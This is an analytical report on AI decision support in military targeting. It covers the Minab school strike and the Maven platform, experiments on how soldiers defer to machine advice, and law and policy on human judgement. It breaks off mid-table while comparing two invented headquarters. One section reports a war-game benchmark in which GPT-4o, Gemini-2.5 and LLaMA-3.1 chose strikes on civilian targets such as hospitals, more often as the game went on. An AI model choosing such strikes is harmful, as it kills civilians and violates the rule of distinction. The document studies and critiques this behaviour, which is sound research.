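The US government had not officially accepted responsibility by late September 2026. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame. He later said he didn't know enough about the strike but was "willing to live with" whatever the report showed, according to The Daily Beast. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

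The official inquiries have been slow. CNN reported, in an article carried by KEYT, that early reviews pointed to US responsibility, but that nobody had ordered the usual next step, an examination of all the relevant imagery and intelligence by analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency. That examination had still not begun in early July. A separate investigation, announced in March, interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation's report had been almost complete for months. Bloomberg later reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow had asked for a release date by 26 October, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced one.

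### Fewer people to check for civilians

The Pentagon had been building an organisation that might have prevented this kind of error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2022 and called for real-time maps of where civilians were and a detailed analysis of the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

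The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 as part of this effort, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) takes these figures from an unreleased Pentagon report. Before the cuts, the center had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies in the basics of reducing civilian harm. Two defence officials said its remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including Minab. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments until he lost his job in the cuts, told Turse that the center had "little to no influence" on operations.

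The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. In the Pentagon, a civilian harm assessment usually means working out after a strike whether it killed or injured civilians. If the assistant does that job, it might help a small staff get through reports faster, but it would not warn anyone before an attack. It also can't replace investigators who visit a site or interview survivors. Without the database, staff would have fewer past cases to test the assistant's answers against.

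In *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Zhang (2026) presents the assistant as a substitute for the people who left. The timing is consistent with that, but there is no public evidence that the assistant does the work of 31 people, or even that the Pentagon expected it to.

The civilian harm team at Central Command, which covers Iran, fell from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Some of them may have an interest in defending the programme, and nobody can test the claim directly, but it is plausible for Minab. If ten specialists had divided 1,000 targets equally and spent five minutes on each, enough to open a recent image and a public map, they would have finished in a little over eight hours. One person would have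 needed more than 83.

A larger team would still have needed access to the target list and the authority to delay a strike. CNN's account of the ignored alerts suggests that a lack of authority may have been a bigger problem than a lack of information.

### Central Command's changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that the new features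 look for facts that would disqualify a target and for mistakes that human reviewers missed.

When Maven flags a contradiction, it serves as a warning. If it finds a school's web page at the coordinates of a supposed barracks, an analyst has a reason to stop. Its role is more ambiguous when it helps decide whether a building is military or civilian, because an analyst can easily take an answer of "military" as confirmation and move on, in which case the same feature helps to clear the strike.

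The Minab strike is evidence of that risk. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch bad intelligence even before it had these features, so they have more reason to rely on it now. Central Command could reduce the danger by requiring a person to check the label's age and a recent image for every planned target, even if the software raises no flag.

The software also needs evidence from outside the faulty record. If it compares a target file with the database that supplied the label, the two will agree even if the label is wrong. Open-source information is more valuable because the people who map a school or build its website don't consult American target data.

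Maven cannot correct the military's master intelligence databases. This restriction is sensible, because software that could correct labels could also mislabel a school as a base. But an analyst may therefore remove a target from one list while the wrong label remains available for other lists. The 2019 note shows what can happen when an analyst finds an error and nobody is responsible for making sure it is corrected.

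No public figures show how many wrong labels the new features have caught, how many they have missed or how often they raise false alarms. A test on Minab itself would prove little, because the developers already know the answer. Central Command could instead collect former military sites around the world that have since become schools, clinics or housing, mix them with active bases, and measure how many of the converted sites the software flags. It would also need to record what analysts do with the flags. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared that outdated intelligence would cause deadly errors.

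The number of other wrong labels matters because the campaign continued. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to a Reuters figure cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Pentagon made the platform a permanent programme in March, within weeks of the attack on the school. The article criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose labels nobody had recently confirmed, while continuing urgent strikes. This would be easier to defend than stopping every strike, which a commander might argue would endanger troops in the middle of a war.

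### The hearing in Washington and later events

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern even if Maven works as the Pentagon describes. If a person approved the target, that approval did not prevent the error, because the person apparently had the same wrong label as the software. An approver could more easily have caught the error if one screen had shown the label's date, the latest image and the 2019 note together.

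In November, Iran accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military campaign and demanded accountability, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). The accusation adds no public evidence about who or what selected the school.

Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection in its sales pitch, TIME reported on 18 November (*Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). The company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser. It faces closer scrutiny from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Yildirim, *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*, 2026).

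The new committees could ask for the Minab target file as well as the company's contracts. The file might show when someone last confirmed the label, whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it.

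## Experiments on how people and language models judge strikes

Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag old intelligence. Researchers have begun to study this kind of reliance in experiments, where they know the right answer and can vary the machine output that people see.

Relying on a machine can go wrong in three ways. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may stop looking because no alert has come. A machine's number may also pull a person's own estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Most experiments on military decisions have tested how people respond to recommendations, and very few have tested how they respond to the absence of an alert or to a machine's numbers.

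### Soldiers and cadets

A large Israeli study found that military personnel were more inclined to distrust an AI targeting system than to defer to it. The study used a close replica of a real system to test how it affected the combat decisions of 2,015 personnel, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

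This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically accept whatever a targeting system recommends. It seems to conflict with the account of the Gaza source who described approving targets in about 20 seconds, but they could both be right, because an experiment can't easily reproduce weeks of pressure from commanders to get through thousands of names.

Whether aversion to machine advice protects civilians depends on what the machine recommends. A sceptical officer may spare someone the machine has wrongly marked as a target, but could also dismiss its warning that children are in a courtyard and approve a strike that kills them.

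Both kinds of mistake have happened in real operations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts that in 2003 errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Military practice with the Patriot was to default to the automated settings.

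Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

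In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. It could also come from other differences between the public and people who get into West Point, or from the timing of the surveys, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

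They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier trials with AI advice. That probably overstates the aversion, because the number of trials is about what we would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, in many of the "rejections" the participant was already right and had no reason to switch.

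Machine labels made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops, who might be carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun and had orders to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind an object detector produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

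The researchers think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw themselves. A sample of 81 could easily miss a small effect, which would still matter over thousands of decisions.

### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred far more in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), the first with 135 people in a laboratory and the second with 423 online. The researchers presented the task as a drone operation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

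In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory | Online |
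|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice was worthless, and it had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of the answers that an expressive humanoid disagreed with, and 65.1% of those that a plain machine disagreed with through a text box.

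Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit people with military expertise. The task also largely tested memory, because participants could not look at the symbol again, whereas the Australian trainees could see whether someone was holding a gun.

That difference may explain much of the gap between the results. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. People seem to rely on a machine most when they have little evidence of their own. An officer who could see only the outside of a closed house in Mosul would have been in much the same position.

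When the robot endorsed their first answer, participants who kept it became about 16 points more confident, even though the endorsement was random. An officer who already believes a house is empty might likewise become more confident when a detector finds nobody.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. They wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it less. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, exposure to news and conversation about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications.

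Reliance on AI advice rose with people's background and then fell. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

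The top of the curve is the least certain part because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching was also not always an error, since the advice was sometimes right. Still, the result is a reason for caution about short introductory courses, which might move staff from suspicion to overconfidence.

Participants who were worse at the task also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. If a force lets its analysts lose the habit of reading images themselves, they may therefore defer to the software more.

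### Advice about civilian lives

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a value judgement, whereas the experiments on aircraft and drones used questions with right answers. Before the test, 62 US military cadets had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation.

The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would result in about six million deaths, and the reverse about four million. After they answered, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the group as a whole moved towards accepting more civilian deaths.

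The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. But no comparison group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers kept asking.

Several cadets said they distrusted the robot's moral judgement, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot swayed about half the cadets it advised, so what people say about trusting AI may be a poor guide to how they act on its advice. This limits what militaries can learn from attitude surveys such as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

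### Silence and numbers

None of these results shows whether people stop looking when a machine raises no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they could not test this, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Australian clips without labels come closer to testing it, but they showed ordinary footage, so trainees had no reason to think a detector had searched the scene and found nothing.

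The concern comes mostly from research on aviation and medicine, where people have worked with automated alarms and diagnostic aids for much longer. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect in targeting, but its size may be quite different. A pilot who misses a fault because no alarm sounded will often find out soon afterwards, whereas a strike team may never learn that it missed a family, so it has less chance to discover that the detector is unreliable.

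Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups of experienced analysts the same drone video with a partly hidden child in it, and telling only one group that a detector was running. The detector would give no alert. If fewer people in that group found the child, or they stopped watching sooner, the difference would measure how much the lack of an alert harmed their search. This measurement would also replace the invented figures used earlier for how much less carefully people look when they have a detector.

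There is even less evidence for anchoring in strike decisions. The closest evidence comes from research outside this setting. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) finds that people tend to average their own judgement with the machine's.

Averaging the two estimates works well if both are reasonable and their errors differ, but it can be dangerous if the software's estimate is badly wrong. In an invented example, an analyst expects 20 civilian casualties, the software forecasts four, and the threshold for higher approval is 15. The average is 12, so the strike no longer needs higher approval. If 20 was right, the average is half as far off as the software's forecast, but the decision is still made at too low a level.

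No published experiment appears to have asked officers for a casualty estimate before and after showing them a machine's figure. In Gaza, officers reportedly compared such figures with fixed limits, so the effect of a machine's figure on their own estimates may have mattered more than whether they trusted AI in general.

### What reduces over-reliance

A common suggestion is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an earlier experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but participants in that experiment were planning healthy meals.

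The military experiments are less encouraging. Holbrook's participants, the West Point cadets and Tossell's cadets all recorded an answer before receiving advice, and many still changed it. Recording an answer first clearly wasn't enough to make them independent of the advice. It may have helped somewhat, but nobody compared these participants with people who saw the advice first.

A record of an analyst's first and final answers is useful because if the answer changed from "probably occupied" to "empty", a commander can ask what new evidence justified the change. The software's disagreement would be a poor reason unless it was based on information the analyst didn't have.

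In the Israeli experiment, explanations made participants less averse to the system, which helps only when its recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make users check the output independently. In targeting, such a design could require users to open a recent image before they see the software's label.

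Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested also changes their behaviour. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no better than the others. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust. It is generally sensible to rely more on a tested system, but the cadets had no way to check the claim about testing.

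Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. To check for such errors, a force could insert training cases with known mistakes into the work of analysts who use targeting software and measure how many they catch.

These remedies assume that the person is free to act on a doubt. Devitt (2022) argues that people can be morally blamed for a decision only if they understand the situation, can intervene and have real control over the choice. An officer who spots an error but can't delay the strike fails the second condition, however well trained. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology.

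### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested how language models treat civilians by putting OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in charge of imaginary countries at war.

Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Another prompt then summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with 10 set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

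Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes, with five each on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets. Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three real attacks in a conflict database. A bridge counted as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The main score for civilian harm was the average value of the dual-use and civilian strikes a model chose.

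| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

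All three models chose some strikes that appear to violate the rule of distinction, and they chose more harmful targets as the war went on. The setting had little effect on how often they struck civilian targets. The only statistically significant difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions. Choosing at random from the list would produce about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided them most of the time. This would not reassure a commander much, because a human planner who proposed bombing a hospital even once would cause alarm.

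The average casualty value also depends heavily on rare choices. Twenty strikes on bridges have an average value of 5, but adding one strike on a hospital raises it to nearly 15. Because the values took no account of the time of day, warnings or how many people were nearby, the average reflects the kinds of target a model selected and doesn't measure how carefully the model would estimate or limit the harm from a particular attack.

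Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the experiment had no human baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether people playing the same game would also have bombed a railway station by the tenth turn.

### Newer models and target files

Newer models have replaced all three, so the benchmark results don't establish how often a current model would choose a hospital. But they show that models can behave very differently in identical conditions, so a military should test the exact version it intends to use and repeat the test after every update.

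The benchmark is even less useful for judging how well a model summarises target files, because summarising doesn't involve choosing what to attack. A model might refuse every unlawful strike in a war game and still leave out the one sentence in a file that shows a building has become a school. Nor would a poor result in the game show that a model summarises documents badly.

A more relevant test would use realistic target files with planted contradictions, such as a 2012 military label and a 2019 analyst's note about a playground. Researchers could count how often the model's summary kept the note, gave both dates and made the conflict clear. They would also need matching files without contradictions, to see how often the model falsely reported one.

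The test should include the officers who read the summaries. If the model left out the note, researchers could record how many officers opened the original file and found it. An officer who reads a fluent summary that doesn't mention a school gets no alert, and the experiments on strike decisions have not yet measured how people respond in that situation.

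## What law and policy require of human judgement

An officer who approves a strike after reading a machine's forecast remains responsible for the decision. The people who plan or decide on an attack must assess the target, the feasible precautions, the likely civilian harm and the expected military gain, then decide whether the harm would be excessive relative to that gain. The duty to call off an attack also applies to others, such as a pilot who sees children at the target and still has time to turn away.

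Commanders are not expected to do all this work alone. Analysts estimate casualties, lawyers give advice, and a commander who accepts an analyst's figure is still exercising judgement. Decision-support systems are software that gathers or ranks information, or makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. The dispute over them is about how much of the work of assessing an attack a machine can do before no person is really judging it.

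### The reasonable commander

Courts judge whether a commander's decision was reasonable, not whether it was the one right answer. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard. An officer can meet it even if a careful decision turns out badly, but a sincere belief is not enough if a careful officer would have checked it.

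"Reasonable use" is the part that is relevant to software. A careful officer would ask how a casualty forecast was produced and how often earlier forecasts were right, as they would with an informant's tip. Few armed forces seem to have the records to answer these questions.

The standard is much less helpful for deciding what counts as "excessive". Applying the rule means comparing deaths, injuries and damage with military advantage, and there is no common unit for doing so. In 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently. It also doubted that commanders with different training and experience would always agree in close cases. It still left the weighing to the reasonable commander, and thought that such commanders would agree about many clear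 cases.

Writing the comparison as a formula shows what is missing:

**excessive if expected civilian casualties > weight × military advantage**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners expect an attack on a mortar to cause four civilian casualties, and they score the advantage of destroying it at 5 out of 10. The casualty limit is that score multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 gives a limit of five, so the attack passes, but a weight of 0.5 lowers the limit to 2.5, so it fails. A learned model might improve the casualty forecast, but no sensor can measure the weight. The score is nearly as hard to measure, because the mortar matters more if troops will cross the open ground in front of it tomorrow, and only people who know the plan can say whether they will.

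### The case against automating the comparison

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, has long argued that legal duties in war rest on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. It accepts that decision-support systems can help people comply with the law and protect civilians, but wants these systems to assist human judgement rather than replace it.

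Legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock argues in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2023) that software which recommends an answer on proportionality is unfit for the purpose, because it produces its output in a fundamentally different way from legal reasoning. A model finds patterns in earlier cases, but a commander needs reasons that apply to the specific attack.

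To train a model to recognise excessive attacks, developers would need many past attacks correctly labelled as excessive or not, and courts have ruled on very few. Militaries could supply thousands of their own approvals instead, but a model trained on those would learn what commanders used to accept. If officers in one campaign routinely accepted 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, the model would treat 20 as normal.

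In a 2024 essay on the "need" for speed, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who also write on the law of military AI, argue that decision-support systems can put civilians at risk simply by increasing the pace and scale of targeting, even when the systems play no part in the proportionality judgement. They call for more patience. This argument is harder for armed forces to accept because it applies to software they already use. The experiments on deference to machine advice give it some support, as do the accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza.

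Defenders of these systems can reply that human judgement is a poor standard to protect. Commanders get tired, treat similar cases differently and seldom write down how they weighed them. A program could show a commander that last week she refused an attack with the same forecast and a more important target. That would be useful and might well change her mind. But the program would only compare her decision with her earlier ones, so it would not detect the error if she had always been too permissive.

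Responsibility is the other weak point in the defenders' case. Devitt argues that blame depends on understanding the situation, and that a person who can't critically examine an AI system's output isn't informed enough to be responsible for acting on it. If software made the comparison and the officer could not see how, the officer would be blamed for a judgement they had not made.

### The case for a duty to use better estimates

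By contrast, Michael Schmitt, the West Point law professor who commented on Israel's daily limits, argued in 2013 that the duty to take precautions might oblige an attacker to use an autonomous weapon if one was available and would harm fewer civilians without giving up military advantage.

The same reasoning applies to estimates. If a force owns a detector that finds people its crews miss, and running it takes seconds, the force would struggle to justify leaving it off. An officer also can't escape the duty by declining to look, because the standard is what an attacker "should have known". The United States made a related case in 2018, when its paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed better assessments of an attack's likely effects among the possible benefits for civilians.

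The duty extends only to feasible precautions. A warning may not be feasible if it would let the target escape, as noted in Just Security. Using a detector could also be infeasible if its false alarms delayed help for troops under fire. The duty also depends on what a force has, so an army doesn't break the law simply because it lacks the software. No court is known to have found an attack unlawful because a force failed to run a program it owned.

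Critics can fairly reply that even where the duty to use a tool applies, it doesn't entitle anyone to rely on the tool. An officer has a legal reason to look again when a detector marks a figure in a courtyard, but must still verify the target when it marks nothing. The precautions argument therefore strongly supports using detectors to warn that civilians may be present, but it supports using them to clear strikes only if somebody has shown that they do better than the checks they would replace, in conditions like those of the strike.

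On proportionality, Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage well on their own, but he thought people could program in a conservative maximum of civilian harm for a given kind of target. A person would still decide how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but before anyone knew the circumstances of the attack. Most critics would have little objection to a maximum that could only block attacks. But if attacks went ahead because they fell below the maximum, it would work like the limits that soldiers said were used in Gaza.

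Schmitt's side has the stronger argument on the factual questions of who is there and what the weapon will do, because ignorance protects no one and a commander can't properly weigh a poor casualty forecast. The critics are more persuasive on the final comparison, since better data don't determine how much weight each consideration deserves. Bo and Dorsey's objection is harder to settle in general because it depends on how much time and authority a particular headquarters gives its reviewers.

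### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on human judgement and autonomy was written for weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

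The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels" of human judgement. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A missile-defence gun and a drone over a city do need different kinds of supervision, but without a definition, an inspector has no standard for judging whether a headquarters complies.

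The directive sets out which weapons need extra review but, as Lawfare points out, doesn't ban any type. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most of these need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers must check, among other things, that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets". The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the review.

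Whether the directive applies to decision-support systems depends on what counts as a weapon system, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers target-finding software inside an armed drone, but probably not a platform such as Maven that displays recommendations to a staff officer. This is open to some argument, because the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which the directive uses, includes equipment and services related to the weapon.

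Under a broad reading, Maven would count as part of a weapon system but would probably still avoid senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to cue potential targets and rank selected ones, provided that an operator keeps control of the selection, and the officer who clicked "approve" would presumably be that operator. The directive's testing rules would apply, however, and they are worth having. They require realistic trials against an adapting enemy and monitoring for changes that call for new tests.

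The directive has rules on the use and testing of AI in weapons, but none for AI that only gives advice. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates this gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and specific testing of AI.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs weapons, if the software can select and engage targets without further human action. That would cover a future system that orders attacks by itself, but it may not cover one whose suggestions people accept in 20 seconds, because a person still intervenes.

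The directive's text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been announced publicly. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, though it keeps commanders accountable for how they use it. It also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days, which could cover decision support even if the directive never does.

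In the meantime, software outside the directive still has to comply with the law of war and a force's own rules. Under the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, personnel are also to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI. Allies use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "clear human responsibility" from NATO's principles. These phrases are vague enough that an officer with 90 seconds to review a target could claim to satisfy all of them.

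Congress may set more specific requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft legislation that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require relevant systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The final law may differ from the committee's text.

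### The United Nations

UN negotiations have concentrated on weapons too. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons and in 2016 set up a group of government experts. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Tan wrote in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about definitions.

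A treaty on autonomous weapons has wide support. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of countries were interested in one that would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and limit all others. In a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025, 42 states urged negotiations based on the group's draft text. But the group works by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can block progress. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

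Even a treaty on these lines might not cover a program that recommends a building to an officer as a target. The General Assembly opened a wider discussion in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked governments for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. A second resolution, in 2025, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These discussions can cover decision-support systems but have not produced binding rules for them.

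### Telling support from replacement

Because the official phrases are so loose, it is more useful to look at how a headquarters works from day to day. An inspector could start by asking whether a strike can be cleared because the software didn't flag it. This may happen in practice even if the written procedure forbids it, so the inspector should compare how analysts handle flagged and unflagged requests. If they spend ten minutes on the flagged ones and none on the rest, they are treating the lack of a flag as clearance.

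American doctrine no longer uses the term for a casualty threshold, but according to an article in Just Security, authority to approve a strike still depends on the level of civilian casualties the rules of engagement tolerate. A commander should know who chose that level, for which operation, and whether a forecast below it counts as permission. The commander should also know who set the detector's threshold, because an engineer may raise it to reduce false alarms without the commander's knowledge, and the detector will then miss more civilians.

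The value of human review depends partly on whether the reviewer has evidence that did not come through the system. When nobody can see the target directly, American rules sometimes require two forms of verification, such as an intercepted call and earlier intelligence about a meeting. If one platform displays both, and both depend on the same old label, the reviewer has only one source. At Minab, a legal review that relied on the same data would not have found the error.

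Devitt gives a medical example of what a reviewer can miss. Developers trained a model to predict serious Covid from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sicker patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to use position as a sign of severe illness. A doctor who saw only the model's prediction could not have noticed this, but one who also examined the patient might have.

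Independent evidence helps little if officers don't have time to use it. Critics have warned Congress, Oliverio reported, that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. A headquarters can test whether its officers have enough time by timing the check. If opening a recent image and telephoning the nearest unit takes six minutes, officers who have 90 seconds per request cannot complete it.

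Finally, a review should check how often people overrule the system and whether anyone records it. The rate means little without an audit of the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers reject five of 1,000 recommendations. If a later audit finds that only those five were wrong, the officers did well. If it finds that 50 were wrong, they caught at most a tenth of them. The record should also separate refusing a recommended strike from dismissing a warning, because the two have opposite effects on civilians. The Senate draft would preserve a record of why the system proposed a target, but an investigator would also need to know why the person agreed.

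### One request, two headquarters

Suppose a brigade asks for an attack on a farm-supply warehouse where intelligence suggests rockets are stored. Nobody is under fire. The software forecasts two civilian casualties in a house next door and raises no flag. But a family of five moved into the rooms above the warehouse on Sunday. A neighbour told a patrol, which reported it, but the software doesn't search the log that contains the report.

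Two headquarters with the same software receive this request, and everything about them is invented.

| | Northern headquarters | Southern headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| If the software raises no flag | The request goes straight to a duty officer for signature | An analyst checks it anyway |
| Casualty threshold | Five, left over from an earlier operation; anything lower may proceed | Two, set by the commander for this operation; it can only send a request higher |
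| Evidence from elsewhere | None | Patrol log and a call to the brigade |
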